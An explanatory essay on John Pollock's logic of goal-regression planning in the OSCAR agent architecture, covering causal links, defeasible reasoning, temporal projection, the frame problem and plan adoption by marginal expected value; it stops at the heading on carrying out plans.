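# John Pollock's theory of goal-regression planning for autonomous agents

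## Planning backwards from a goal, and how standard planners did it

Goal-regression planning is a method of deciding what to do by working backwards from a goal. The planner looks for an action that would achieve the goal under some condition, makes that condition the next goal, and repeats the process until it reaches conditions that already hold. John L. Pollock, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, set out to give the method a precise logic in his 1998 paper *The Logical Foundations of Goal-Regression Planning in Autonomous Agents*.

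The paper was part of Pollock's larger project of building OSCAR, a computer architecture for a rational agent. He was building it partly to test his own philosophy. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that a theory of rationality cannot be correct if nobody can implement it. In *OSCAR*, Pollock says the design is guided by the idea that a generally intelligent agent has to manage in surroundings about which it knows very little. He divided such an agent's thinking into epistemic cognition, about what to believe, and practical cognition, about what to do. Practical cognition includes choosing goals and making, adopting and carrying out plans.

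### Planning conditionals

Pollock traces the idea of planning backwards at least to Aristotle and thinks people mostly plan this way. Someone who wants a fire may notice that lighting a match would start one if they had a match and some tinder. Having a match and tinder then becomes the next goal to plan for.

Such a step relies on knowing what Pollock calls a planning conditional, written (A/C) ➤ G. It means that doing action A when precondition C holds makes G true. One action can appear in many planning conditionals because its effects depend on the circumstances. For example, lighting a match starts a fire if there is tinder, but it can cause an explosion if the room is full of gas.

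Working backwards usually saves effort, because only a few of the many actions an agent could take at any moment bear on its goal. *Regression Planning*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes a planner that works this way as searching through subgoals rather than states of the world.

### From Green to UCPOP

According to Pollock's *Planning Agents*, the first AI planner was Cordell Green's, which reasoned deductively about plans. In *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (1969), Green extended resolution, a mechanical procedure for proving theorems in logic, so that a proof would yield the solution to a problem. His program QA3 solved puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, and some practical problems for a simple robot. Its axioms described situations and referred explicitly to states of the world. From these it proved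 constructively that a state with the desired properties exists, so the proof also showed how to reach that state.

This was laborious because the program had to establish all the unchanged facts again after every change of state. Raphael (1970), in *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables*, counted this among the approach's major disadvantages. A robot that had pushed a box across a room, for example, would have to prove that the door was still where it had been. This difficulty is part of what AI researchers call the frame problem, which is how to reason correctly about what an action changes and what it leaves alone.

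STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971, avoided the problem by sparing the machine most of the reasoning. Every action in STRIPS comes with a list of preconditions, an add-list of the facts it makes true and a delete-list of the facts it makes false. For walking from a library to a clock outside, the precondition is being in the library, the add-list contains being at the clock, and the delete-list contains being in the library. Any fact on neither the add-list nor the delete-list stays as it was. The planner can therefore look up an action's consequences in the lists instead of proving them.

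A person still has to write the lists, and Pollock calls the device a helpful kludge. In his example, feeding a cat makes it very slightly heavier. A sensible person would normally leave that effect off the add-list, but it matters if the cat is balancing on a board that will collapse under the extra weight. Because the right lists depend on the problem, the human operator must partly solve it before the planner can start. Almost all later planners nonetheless followed STRIPS in building the effects into the actions.

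Two standard planners matter most for Pollock. SNLP, by David McAllester and David Rosenblitt (1991), uses causal links to record why each step is in the plan. Pollock credits McAllester and Rosenblitt with causal links, although Austin Tate had used a version of them in the planner NONLIN in 1977. In SNLP, an action has the same effects whenever an agent performs it. UCPOP, by Scott Penberthy and Daniel Weld (1992), added conditional effects, which occur only if some further condition holds. For example, carrying a briefcase to the office also moves a paycheck there, but only if the paycheck is in the briefcase. Pollock points out that allowing conditional effects is equivalent to allowing several planning conditionals for one action. His own planner differs in storing these conditionals as ordinary background knowledge, which the agent can reason about and add to.

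### What a plan consists of

Pollock represents a plan by its steps, causal links, ordering constraints and goal. A step differs from the action it prescribes, because a plan may call for the same action twice. For example, a person with no money might have to beg for the bus fare to the shop and then beg again there for money to buy food.

A causal link has the basic form n₁ ➞ subgoal ➞ n₂. It records that step n₁ brings about the subgoal, a condition that step n₂ needs. (Pollock's full version also lists the goal that n₂ serves, which he finds convenient for proving theorems.) Every plan also has two dummy steps: *start*, which supplies the links for conditions that hold from the outset, and *finish*, which receives the links for the final goal. The links explain the plan and help in building it. If a step fails during execution, the agent can also use them to find out what depended on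 that step.

The ordering constraints in a partial-order plan fix the order of two steps only where that order is known to matter. Any complete ordering of the steps that respects these constraints is a *linearization* of the plan. An agent that adopts the plan is indifferent between its linearizations, so the plan achieves its goal only if every linearization does.

There are two reasons to leave the order of steps open. The usual one is that an arbitrarily chosen order may clash with steps the planner adds later, forcing it to go back and try another. Putting off such choices is called least-commitment planning. Pollock adds that the better order can depend on the circumstances in which the plan is carried out. A plan for baking bread includes turning on the oven and fetching the flour, and which is easier to do first depends on whether the baker is standing by the oven or the cupboard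 at the time, which nobody can know when making the plan.

### Building a plan

The planner builds plans using three operations. If the goal is already true, it proposes a *null plan*, which has no steps. Otherwise, it uses *goal regression*, in which it looks for a planning conditional (A/C) ➤ G whose result is the goal, and then for a plan to achieve C. If it finds this subplan, it adds a final step that prescribes A, which produces a plan for G.

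With these two operations, the planner soon encounters goals of the form "G₁ and G₂", such as having a match and having tinder. A single action rarely achieves both halves. The third operation therefore *splits the conjunctive goal*. The planner makes a separate plan for each half and merges the two, pooling their steps, causal links and ordering constraints. Merging does not order the steps of one subplan relative to those of the other, which produces partial-order plans but also causes problems.

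Pollock (1998), in *Reasoning Defeasibly about Plans*, a technical report on the OSCAR planner, illustrates this with a small problem. Horatio is in the library. He wants to know Beethoven's birthday, and he wants to know the time. Three planning conditionals are available:

- (ask the librarian / in the library) ➤ knows Beethoven's birthday
- (read the clock / at the clock) ➤ knows the time
- (go to the clock / in the library) ➤ at the clock and not in the library

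Take the birthday first. Regression from "knows Beethoven's birthday" finds the action of asking the librarian, with being in the library as the new subgoal. Horatio is there already, so a null plan covers the subgoal, and the finished subplan has one step:

1. Ask the librarian.

Its causal link is *start* ➞ in the library ➞ step 1.

For the time, regression finds reading the clock, which requires being at the clock. A second regression finds going to the clock, which requires being in the library, and that again is already true. This subplan has two steps, which keep their own numbers when the plans merge:

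2. Go to the clock.
3. Read the clock.

Step 3 has to come after step 2 because step 2 puts the agent at the clock, where it must be for step 3 (step 2 ➞ at the clock ➞ step 3). For step 2, the agent has to be in the library, which is already true at the start (*start* ➞ in the library ➞ step 2).

Each subplan works on its own. Merging them produces a three-step plan whose only constraint is that step 3 comes after step 2. This allows three orders: ask, go, read; go, ask, read; and go, read, ask. In the last two, Horatio leaves the library before asking his question, and there is no librarian at the clock. The merged plan fails because a partial-order plan must work in every order it allows.

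### Undermining, and two ways to repair it

In Pollock's terms, step 2 *undermines* the causal link *start* ➞ in the library ➞ step 1, because the condition may no longer hold when step 1 needs it. In general, a step n undermines a link n₁ ➞ subgoal ➞ n₂ if, in at least one linearization of the plan, n falls between n₁ and n₂ and the steps up to and including n make the subgoal false.

The simplest repair is an ordering constraint that prevents n from falling between n₁ and n₂. Most planners decide at once whether to put n before n₁ or after n₂. OSCAR can also leave that open and forbid only the interval between them. In Horatio's case, nothing can come before *start*, so going to the clock must come after asking the librarian. The plan's only possible order is now ask, go, read.

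Ordering the steps does not always help. Pollock borrows an example from the planning researcher Pednault, in which a briefcase is at home with a paycheck inside, and its owner wants the briefcase at the office and the paycheck at home. The paycheck is already at home, so splitting the goal and merging the subplans gives a plan with one step, taking the briefcase to the office. That step also takes the paycheck away from home, which undermines the link *start* ➞ paycheck at home ➞ *finish*. Because the link spans the whole plan, the step cannot be moved before or after it.

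Penberthy and Weld's remedy, *confrontation*, is to stop the harmful effect from occurring. The planner finds the planning conditional responsible for the harm, which in this case is that taking the briefcase to the office removes the paycheck from home if the briefcase is at home and the paycheck is in it. It then adopts the goal of making some part of that precondition false before the harmful step. The plan needs the briefcase to be at home, so the planner adds a step that takes the paycheck out before the briefcase is carried to the office. Confrontation could not have solved Horatio's problem, because going to the clock gets him there and takes him out of the library under the same condition.

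Either repair deals with one undermining at a time. Others may remain, and confrontation adds steps that could cause new ones, so the planner has to check the repaired plan again.

SNLP and UCPOP search for *threats* rather than actual underminings. A step threatens a causal link if it could fall within the link's interval and, according to some planning conditional, its action would make the needed subgoal false under some condition, even if the plan never makes that condition true. If the paycheck is lying on the kitchen table, for example, taking the briefcase to the office threatens the link that keeps the paycheck at home but does not undermine it. UCPOP would still respond to the threat, while OSCAR would respond only to an actual undermining. Pollock does not claim that this saves much work when the response is confrontation, because the condition to be established (the paycheck is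 not in the briefcase) already holds, a null plan achieves it, and finding this out takes about as much work as searching for an undermining and not finding one. If the response is an ordering constraint, it restricts the plan unnecessarily, which can cause trouble later in planning or make the plan less efficient to execute.

### Conclusions that an agent may have to withdraw

Conventional planners make these checks and repairs before they propose a merged plan. Pollock reverses the order, arguing that an agent that is still discovering facts may never be able to finish checking. It would have to establish that nothing it knows implies a conflict, and no program can always confirm that a conclusion does not follow. His planner uses *defeasible reasoning*, first concluding that the merged plan will work and then looking for reasons to withdraw that conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia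 of Philosophy, Roderick Chisholm and Pollock began the study of this kind of reasoning.

Pollock knows that he can usually feed his cat by opening a can of food, emptying it into a bowl and putting the bowl in front of the cat. He also knows that this will not work if the cat is chasing a mouse, is comatose, or has been frightened by the noise of the dishwasher. The list of exceptions is endless, so he could never act if he had to rule them all out first. It is reasonable for him to conclude that the cat will eat, and to withdraw that conclusion if he hears the dishwasher start. The noise is a *defeater*, a finding that requires a reasoner to give up a conclusion it was right to draw.

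A deductive conclusion still follows when premises are added, but a defeasible conclusion may have to be withdrawn, either because of new information or because the reasoner thinks further about what it already knew. Horatio's case is of the second kind. The three planning conditionals contain everything he needs to see the flaw in the merged plan, but he has to put them together. Until he does, it is reasonable to believe that two plans, each good on its own, are good together. That belief is defeated when he discovers that going to the clock takes him away from the librarian. The plan with the added ordering constraint then becomes the new candidate, and it is equally defeasible.

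## What a plan can be expected to bring about

Horatio's repaired plan is to ask the librarian, go to the clock and read it. The last step works only if he is still at the clock when he tries to read it, and nothing in the plan keeps him there. A friend might call him away first. Standard planners ignore such possibilities and treat a condition, once achieved, as true until a step of the plan makes it false.

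AI researchers often say that goal-regression planning relies on the "STRIPS assumption", which, taken literally, means that nothing in the world changes unless the plan changes it. Pollock calls the assumption silly, because people plan all the time without believing it. They believe only that the particular conditions their plan needs will last long enough, and they know they could be wrong.

Justifying this limited expectation again raises the frame problem, which had made Green's deductive approach so laborious. Pollock's 1998 companion paper, *Perceiving and Reasoning about a Changing World*, says that deductive programs needed "frame axioms", each stating that some event does not change some fact, and that these soon outnumbered the axioms about change. Several researchers proposed a defeasible presumption that things do not change. According to the survey *Defeasible Reasoning*, the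 frame problem led AI researchers to rediscover defeasible reasoning in the early 1980s. They called it "nonmonotonic logic" and did not know of the philosophers' work on it.

### Temporal projection

Pollock's version of the presumption is *temporal projection*. Believing that something is true at one time is a defeasible reason to believe that it is true at a later time, and the reason weakens as the gap grows. A robot that has to compare two meters but can look at only one at a time needs this principle, because when it turns to the second meter, it needs a reason to think that the first meter's reading hasn't changed.

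Pollock argues that an agent could not learn from experience that objects tend to keep their properties. To check this, it would have to observe the same object twice, and it recognises objects largely by their perceptible properties. If those properties changed wildly, it could not tell which object was which. The agent must therefore start with a general presumption of stability, which experience can then refine.

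How fast the reason weakens depends on ρ, the probability that a proposition true now will be true one unit of time later. If changes in successive units are independent, the probability that it is true after Δt units is ½(2ρ − 1)^Δt + ½. This falls towards one half, where the old observation gives no reason to think the proposition either true or false. Pollock measures the strength of reasons on a scale where a probability of one half counts as 0 and certainty as 1, so the strength of a projection is (2ρ − 1)^Δt. He arbitrarily sets ρ at 0.999.

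In one of Pollock's tests, an object named Fred looks red to OSCAR at time 1 and blue at time 30, and OSCAR has to infer its colour at time 50. The projection that Fred is still red has a strength of about 0.90, and the projection that it is still blue has a strength of 0.96, so OSCAR concludes that Fred is blue. If the two strengths were equal, the projections would defeat each other and OSCAR could not conclude either colour.

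### Propositions that do not project

Projection does not work for every proposition. Suppose an agent knows at noon that the cat is in the kitchen, and sees at one o'clock that it is not. The agent should expect the cat to be out of the kitchen at two, because the later observation gives the stronger projection. Now take an unrelated proposition, such as "the bank is open". The statement "the cat is in the kitchen or the bank is open" was true at noon because the cat was in the kitchen. If the agent projects this statement to two o'clock and combines it with the cat's absence, it can conclude that the bank is open, even though it has no evidence about the bank.

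Pollock concludes from the general case of "P or Q" that projection applies only to some propositions, which he calls *temporally projectible*. If P and Q are both projectible, so is "P and Q", but "P or Q" generally is not. Some denials are projectible and others are not. "The ball is red" seems projectible, but "the ball is not red" seems not to be, because it amounts to "the ball is blue or green or yellow" and so on. "Jones is not alive" is projectible because it amounts to "Jones is dead". Some simple statements are not projectible either, such as "it is 3 pm", since its being 3 pm now is no reason to expect it to be 3 pm in an hour.

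Pollock has no general test of projectibility and calls the lack of one an unsolved philosophical problem. As a stopgap, OSCAR accepts as projectible simple statements, denials that involve a listed either-or property such as being alive or dead, and conjunctions of these. Pollock expects this approach to be inadequate in the long run.

He also argues that every theory of temporal projection faces the same problem, and that other researchers had overlooked it. White gives this some support in *The Frame Problem and the Semantics of Classical Proofs*, finding that current logical approaches to the frame problem do not allow uniform substitution (replacing one expression with another throughout) and tracing the difficulty to Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle. Every emerald seen so far is green, but it is also "grue", which means green if first seen before a certain future date and blue otherwise.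 The puzzle is why people may infer that all emeralds are green but not that all emeralds are grue.

### When two projections conflict

Projecting even projectible propositions forward in time can lead to conflicting conclusions. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed this in 1986 with an example about a loaded gun, the Yale shooting problem, which Pollock retells with a match. The match is dry and unlit, and a moment later someone strikes it. By a causal law, a dry match burns when struck. If the agent projects the match's dryness to the moment of striking, it can infer that the match will burn. If the agent instead projects the match's unlit state, it can infer that the match will stay unlit. Temporal projection alone gives no reason to prefer either conclusion.

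The usual remedy, which Yoav Shoham suggested in 1986, is to make projections in chronological order. The agent first projects that the match will stay dry, since nothing has yet happened to prevent it. It then infers that the match will burn, which blocks the later projection that the match will still be unlit.

Henry Kautz found a case where the remedy goes wrong. In Pollock's slightly modified version, a driver parks a car and later finds it gone. The driver knows that a thief took it at either one o'clock or two o'clock, and has no reason to favour either time. But an agent that projects in chronological order will conclude that the car was still there after one o'clock, and therefore that the thief came at two.

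According to Pollock, a causal law creates the conflict in the case of the match, but no such law connects the projections about the car. He therefore orders projections in time only where a causal law connects them. OSCAR does this with a defeater. If a causal law makes a proposition false when an action occurs under certain conditions, and the action occurs under those conditions, the agent loses its reason for projecting that proposition past the action. Striking a dry match removes the reason to expect it to stay unlit, but nothing removes the reason to expect it to stay dry until it is struck. No law gives priority to the earlier projection about the car, so on Pollock's account the agent has no ground for choosing two o'clock.

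Planning conditionals must therefore express causal laws. Pollock takes these to be laws of nature rather than generalisations that merely happen to be true. If the only green-eyed mathematician named Bartholomew in history dislikes coffee, then it is true that every green-eyed mathematician named Bartholomew dislikes coffee, but renaming another green-eyed mathematician Bartholomew would not make him dislike it.

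One objection is that people rarely know the full law behind an everyday action. To light, a match needs to be dry, have oxygen and be sheltered from the wind, and nobody can list every condition. Pollock replies that an agent only needs to be confident that some further background condition would complete the law, and that this condition nearly always holds. The agent can then treat the condition as already achieved and ignore it in planning.

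Pollock also ran a longer version of the shooting problem in OSCAR. At time 20, Jones is alive and the gun is loaded. Someone fires the gun at time 30, which kills Jones 10 units later if the gun is still loaded. Someone resuscitates Jones at time 45, which takes 5 units. When asked whether Jones is alive at time 60, OSCAR first concludes that he is, by projection from time 20. It withdraws this conclusion when it considers the shot, and infers that the gun was still loaded at 30 and that Jones was dead at 45. It then concludes that Jones is alive at 60 because he was resuscitated.

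Pollock described this as, to his knowledge, the first implemented and fully general solution to the frame problem. He considered two earlier programs, one by Loui and one by Kartha and Lifschitz, too limited to qualify. *The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also regards the technical problem as more or less solved, but cites Shanahan (1997) and Lifschitz (2015) in support. According to that article, a full solution must handle simultaneous actions, uncertain effects, continuous change and indirect effects.

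Pollock illustrates continuous change with two colliding billiard balls. He argues that OSCAR can predict where they end up, provided that someone directs it to consider the possible collision. On indirect effects, he points out that OSCAR infers the effects of an action only when it has an interest in them. Striking a match also displaces some air, but OSCAR will not infer this unless it matters. To handle simultaneous actions and uncertain effects, Pollock had to change his account of what a plan achieves.

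### Expectable results

Because projection is defeasible, Pollock cannot define what will definitely be true after a plan. He defines what an agent can reasonably expect, which he calls an *expectable result*. His definition, R2, starts from an initial state and a set of planning conditionals, and builds up the sequence of actions one at a time. A proposition P is an expectable result of the sequence in any of four cases:

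1. The sequence is empty, P is projectible, and P is true at the start.
2. P is projectible, and according to a planning conditional the last action brings about P under a condition that is an expectable result of the earlier actions.
3. P is projectible and was an expectable result of the earlier actions. In addition, there is no planning conditional by which the last action makes P, or a part of P, false under a condition that is an expectable result of the earlier actions.
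4. P is a conjunction, and each of its parts is an expectable result of the sequence.

In Horatio's plan, being in the library is an expectable result at the start by clause 1, and it remains an expectable result after he asks his question by clause 3. When he goes to the clock, being at the clock becomes an expectable result by clause 2. Being in the library is no longer an expectable result, because he is not in the library once he goes to the clock.

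Clause 3 combines temporal projection with its defeater. The harmful effect need not be projectible. If a plan depends on a ball staying red and one step paints it another colour, the step ruins the plan even though "not red" is not projectible, because the agent loses its reason to expect a red ball as soon as the ball stops being red.

A partial-order plan has an expectable result only if all its linearizations do. R2 also makes more of the planning process defeasible. A null plan for something that is true now relies on it staying true until the agent needs it, and goal regression relies on the new step's effect lasting until then.

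### How "or" can hide a flaw

The restriction to projectible propositions looks like a technicality, but without it a planner can overlook a fatal flaw. Pollock shows this with an example in letters, which a story makes easier to follow. A person outside a flat wants to get in (G1) and to get rid of the old receipts in a coat pocket (G2). A spare key is under the mat (C1) and there is a bin nearby (D1). The planning conditionals are:

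- (A1/C1) ➤ C2: if the key is under the mat, picking it up and pocketing it puts the key in the pocket.
- (A2/C2) ➤ G1: if the key is in the pocket, going to the door gets the person in.
- (A2/C3) ➤ G1: if a flatmate is at home, going to the door also gets the person in.
- (A3/D1) ➤ G2: if there is a bin nearby, emptying the pocket into it gets rid of the receipts.
- (A3/D1) ➤ not-C2: emptying the pocket into the bin also means that the key is not in the pocket.

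The planner finds A1 followed by A2 for G1, and A3 for G2. The merged plan allows A3 to come between A1 and A2, in which case the person throws away the key before reaching the door. Checking the plan reveals that A3 undermines the link A1 ➞ C2 ➞ A2. The planner can repair the plan by requiring A3 to come before A1 or after A2.

Now suppose subgoals do not have to be projectible. A1 achieves C2, so it also achieves "C2 or C3". A2 works if C2 is true and also if C3 is true, so it works if "C2 or C3" is true. The planner can therefore build a plan for G1 with the same two actions but a different causal link, A1 ➞ (C2 or C3) ➞ A2.

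When the planner merges this plan with A3, it checks whether A3 makes "C2 or C3" false. The planning conditionals do not imply this, because throwing away the key does not mean that the flatmate is out. The planner therefore detects no conflict and allows A3 to come between the other two steps. But the actions are the same as before, and the person still cannot expect to get in without the key. As with the cat and the bank, the only reason to believe the "or" statement was that its first half was true. R2 avoids the mistake because "C2 or C3" is not projectible, so it cannot serve as a subgoal.

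### Goals of any logical form

R2 assumes that goals and conditions are simple statements, their negations, or conjunctions of these. Pollock drops this assumption because a proposition's projectibility depends on its meaning, not its logical form. In his revised definition, R6, anything that follows from an expectable result by logic or known laws of nature is also an expectable result. He adds a corresponding planning rule that lets an agent pursue a goal by planning for something else that guarantees it. Pollock calls the unrestricted rule a "computational nightmare", but shows that a planner needs the rule only at the first step of its search. He left it out of the OSCAR planner he described in 1998.

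Once effects can take any form, an action may guarantee that two conditions will not both hold without determining which one fails. In Pollock's example, a player throws a ball at a target on a wall, and the ball then falls into one of two buckets. The player can reliably hit the target but cannot control which bucket the ball falls into. Both buckets start empty, and the goal is to hit the target and have both buckets empty afterwards.

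Throwing the ball is obviously a bad plan for this goal, but R2's clauses do not rule it out. There is no planning conditional by which the throw puts the ball in bucket 1, and none by which it puts the ball in bucket 2. Clause 3 lets the agent expect each bucket to stay empty, and clause 4 lets it expect both to stay empty. But the agent also knows that the ball will fall into one of them. Its expectations therefore contradict each other, so anything follows from them.

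Under R6, the agent gives up both expectations. The throw *collectively undermines* them, since they cannot both hold after it and the agent cannot tell which will fail. Without a safeguard, the agent would also have to stop expecting the door to stay shut, along with everything else it expected, because if the buckets will not both be empty, "both buckets are empty and the door is shut" will also be false. R6 therefore lets an expectation stand if the others in the group already conflict without it. The expectations about the two buckets conflict on their own, so the agent can still expect the door to stay shut. But it cannot expect bucket 1 to stay empty, because the expectations about bucket 2 and the door do not conflict.

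The conflict can involve conditions that the plan does not mention. Suppose the player only wants to hit the target and keep bucket 1 empty. The plan has no causal link about bucket 2, but the ball may still fall into bucket 1. To find the problem, the planner has to consider the agent's expectation about bucket 2 as well as the plan's causal links.

### Joint actions and destroyed objects

Pollock extends the theory to simultaneous actions by letting the action in a planning conditional be a combination of actions. For example, if a table weighs less than 100 pounds, lifting both sides at once raises it off the floor, which lifting either side alone would not do.

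The theory also covers plans that create or destroy objects. Suppose an agent wants to put block A on block B, but block C is already on B. Many planners assume a fixed set of objects, so they can only look for a way to move C. Pollock's agent needs no block to be on B, and it can achieve this by moving C or by destroying it with a ray gun. Goals therefore need careful wording. An agent that wants every light in the room to be on could succeed by smashing the ones that are off, unless the goal specifies the lights that are there at the start.

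### Plans that cannot branch

An agent can use R6 to recognize when an uncertain outcome spoils a plan, but R6 does not help it plan around that uncertainty. Pollock considers someone who throws a tennis ball straight up over the net. Nobody can throw perfectly straight, so the ball will land on one side or the other. Suppose the thrower wants it back. The action needed to retrieve it depends on which side it lands on, so a person would wait to see where it lands.

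This is *contingency planning*, in which the agent plans separately for each possible outcome and then carries out the part that fits what happens. Pollock's plans cannot include conditional steps. Other researchers had worked on conditional plans since at least 1976, but Pollock leaves extending his own theory to them for future work.

The restriction to projectible propositions adds to the difficulty. Suppose the thrower has a dog that will fetch the ball from either side. The plan then needs no branches: throw the ball, then call the dog. But the second step requires that the ball be on the near side or the far side. This "or" statement is not projectible, so under Pollock's rules, the planner cannot use it to connect the two steps.

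## Choosing which plans to adopt and carrying them out

An agent can reasonably expect a plan to achieve its goal and still have good reason not to carry it out. The plan's drawbacks may outweigh the value of the goal, or the plan may interfere with something more important. Pollock therefore treats making plans as only one of four tasks of practical cognition, alongside adopting goals, adopting plans and executing them.

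### How the four tasks fit together

Goals often come from what the agent learns about its surroundings. In *Against Optimality*, Pollock imagines a rover on another planet that sees a sandstorm coming and adopts the goal of finding shelter. He treats general desires, such as the desire to avoid sandstorms, as dispositions to form goals like this one. He does not think the goal of finding shelter is part of a standing goal of never being caught in a sandstorm, because being caught once would make the standing goal permanently unachievable and leave the rover with no reason to avoid the next storm.

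Once the agent has a goal, practical cognition passes epistemic cognition a query about which plans would achieve it. Epistemic cognition constructs the plans by reasoning about them. It carries out most of this construction, although Pollock counts the task as a practical one. Practical cognition then evaluates the plans, decides which to adopt and directs their execution.

Answering a question can also require planning. Someone planning to make a peanut butter sandwich may realise that they don't know where the peanut butter is. They then adopt the goal of finding out and need a plan, such as looking in the cupboards, which may raise further questions. Plans and questions cannot keep giving rise to each other indefinitely, because an agent needs some beliefs before it can plan anything. Pollock concludes that epistemic cognition must have a default way of tackling questions that does not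 depend on planning. An agent can override this default, as students do when they decide to answer the easy exam questions first.

Pollock holds that the sole purpose of epistemic cognition is to help solve practical problems. The philosopher David Hitchcock finds this too restrictive. In *John L. Pollock's theory of rationality* (1999), he points out that the ancient Greek cosmologists wanted to know the shape of the earth without having any practical use for the answer. Pollock's architecture could accommodate them, since an agent that likes understanding things can adopt understanding as a goal. But that agent would be pursuing knowledge for its own sake, which supports Hitchcock's objection.

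In his 1998 paper, Pollock distinguishes proposing a plan, which makes it a candidate, from adopting it, which means forming the intention to execute it. An agent may find several plans for the same goal and will typically adopt only the best. The 1998 OSCAR planner does not make this choice; it only concludes that a plan will achieve its goal. In *Planning Agents*, Pollock allows that drawing this conclusion can perhaps count as adopting the plan, as long as planning ignores costs and benefits. When planning considers them, an agent may draw the conclusion and still be right to reject the plan.

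### Why an agent cannot just pick the best plan

The obvious way to choose is by *expected value*. For each possible outcome O of an action A, the agent multiplies the value of the outcome, U(O), by its probability if the agent performs the action. It then adds up the results:

EV(A) = Σ U(O) × prob(O/A)

Classical decision theory applies this formula to single actions and requires the agent to choose one with the highest expected value. Pollock objects that agents often have to choose actions together. Suppose an agent has a one-ton truck and wants to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver. It could take both at once and risk damaging the springs, or take only one of the metals. Of these single actions, taking both at once may have the highest expected value. But if there is time, two trips would be better, and the agent can see this only by comparing plans.

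Most researchers working on planning with probabilities applied the classical rule to plans, so that an agent should adopt a plan only if no competing plan has a higher expected value. Pollock objects that plans differ in scope and that an agent can nearly always improve a plan by adding to it.

In his example, an office robot has to deliver a copy of a document to either of two offices. Office 1 is easier to reach, so the plan to go there has the higher expected value. But the robot could also go to office 2 and then recharge its battery. This plan is worth more than the first and still competes with it, because nobody needs a second copy. Going to office 1 and then recharging is worth even more, and the robot could keep adding errands in this way. Since almost every plan has a better competitor, the rule would leave the robot with no plan it could adopt.

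Forbidding plans that combine unrelated goals would not help, because the two-trip plan for the gold and silver is such a plan. Comparing only *universal plans*, which settle what the agent will do for the rest of its existence, would leave nothing to add, but no realistic agent could construct one. Even if it took account of only 300 yes-or-no features of the world, it would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰. Pollock cites an estimate that the universe contains only 10⁷⁸ elementary particles.

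He also gives a puzzle that people solve easily without a universal plan. There are 300 blocks on a table, each with a button that makes a robot arm try to remove it. Each block removed earns $100, and each push costs $2. Half the blocks are likely to be greasy. The arm always removes a clean block but removes a greasy one only 10% of the time. The player has 300 chances to push a button and can pay $1 between pushes to see which blocks are left.

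The first push of a button has a 55% chance of success, so it is worth $53 on average. If the block stays put, it must be greasy, and a second push is worth only $8. The best plan is therefore to push every button once and never pay to look. Everyone Pollock asked found this plan quickly, but none of the planners he surveyed could solve the problem. A universal plan would have to cover roughly 10⁷⁴⁴ possible states of the player's knowledge, and the simple plan reaches almost none of them.

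### The master plan

An agent also has to consider the plans it has already adopted. Recharging a battery is worth little if the agent is about to replace it, and using a truck takes more effort if the agent has sent it across town as part of another plan. A new plan can also ruin an old one, which the agent would not discover by calculating the new plan's expected value in isolation.

Pollock therefore has the agent judge a new plan by what it adds to the *master plan*, the combination of all the plans it has adopted but not yet executed. If M is the master plan and P is the new plan, the *marginal expected value* of P is:

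MEV(P, M) = EV(M + P) − EV(M)

For example, suppose someone is considering two plans. Plan P is to collect a parcel from town. The parcel is worth 10 to them and the drive has a value of −6, so the plan is worth 4 on its own. Plan Q is to see a film in the afternoon, which is worth 7 on its own. Judged separately, Q is better. But this person already plans to drive into town and has a meeting that afternoon worth 15. Since P needs no extra drive, it adds 10 to the master plan. Q would make them miss the meeting, so it adds 7 − 15 = −8. They should adopt P and reject Q.

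Unlike a universal plan, a master plan covers only the situations that appear in the adopted plans. Thirty plans with ten steps each give a master plan with 300 instructions, which is large but manageable.

Improving the master plan may also require removing something from it. If a robot truck plans to refuel at one station and then learns of a cheaper one, it has to drop the old plan when it adopts the new one, or it will visit both. An agent that planned to carry the gold and silver together has to replace one plan with two. Pollock's final rule covers all such changes. If MΔC is the result of making change C to the master plan M, the change is rational if and only if EV(MΔC) is greater than EV(M). He calls this approach *locally global planning*, because the agent makes small plans but judges them by their effect on the master plan.

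One difficulty is that the agent might have to check every new plan against everything else it intends to do, which could be as hard as planning its whole life again. Pollock answers that the agent can assume by default that the values of plans add up, so that EV(M + P) = EV(M) + EV(P), and then look for exceptions. He argues that it is reasonable to expect unrelated facts not to change a probability or a value unless there is reason to think they do. The person in the example would start by valuing P at 4 and Q at 7, then correct these figures on remembering the drive and the meeting. The 1998 planner similarly assumes that two plans will work together until it finds a conflict. However, Pollock leaves open whether an agent can find the exceptions efficiently.

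### Adopting good plans and replacing them

Pollock gives two reasons why an agent should not aim to find the best possible master plan. First, any master plan that leaves some choices open could probably be improved by settling them, so there may be no best plan short of a universal plan. Second, even if there were a best plan, the agent could not know it had found it, because its reasoning never ends and it might always find a better one.

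Pollock's agent adopts good plans and replaces them when it finds better ones. It starts with an empty master plan and, for as long as it exists, keeps considering possible changes, making each one that raises the plan's expected value. The agent uses goal regression to find changes worth considering. A plan that achieves a valuable goal without excessive effort or resources will usually be worth more than doing nothing, whereas a randomly assembled plan probably will not.

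This resembles *satisficing*, Herbert Simon's idea that an agent should set a threshold and accept a plan that reaches it. But a satisficer keeps a good enough plan even if a better one turns up, while Pollock's agent switches to the better one. Pollock's agent will also accept a plan below a satisficer's threshold, provided that the plan is better than nothing and the agent has not found a better one.

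### Planning with probabilities

In the 1998 theory, the agent judges a plan by whether it can be expected to achieve its goal. In the later theory, the agent also has to estimate how likely the plan is to succeed and what it will cost. It must check for more kinds of conflict too, because anything in the master plan that changes a probability or value on which the new plan depends now counts as a conflict, not just an undermined causal link. The agent can still try to repair conflicts in the old ways, by adding ordering constraints or by confrontation. Pollock takes the value of a partial-order plan to be that of its worst linearization.

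Probabilities also let an agent plan for goals it does not have yet. A traveller in tiger country has no goal of escaping from a tiger until one appears, but may still be wise to carry a gun. Pollock suggests working out what escaping would be worth if a tiger appeared, and multiplying this by the probability that one will.

An agent will not know most of the probabilities it needs. In a 2007 overview of OSCAR, Pollock proposes filling the gaps defeasibly. Suppose that 60% of people with Bernard's symptoms have a certain disease. The figure is 80% for those who also test positive on one test, and 75% for those who test positive on another. Bernard tests positive on both. The laws of probability alone allow any answer from 0 to 1, but Pollock argues that the agent can reasonably expect the probability to be:

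rs(1 − a) / (a(1 − r − s) + rs)

Here a is 0.6, r is 0.8 and s is 0.75, which gives about 0.89. We get the same answer if we assume that the two test results are independent among people who have the disease, and also among those who do not. The agent should withdraw the estimate if it learns, for example, that both tests tend to make the same mistakes.

### Carrying out a plan

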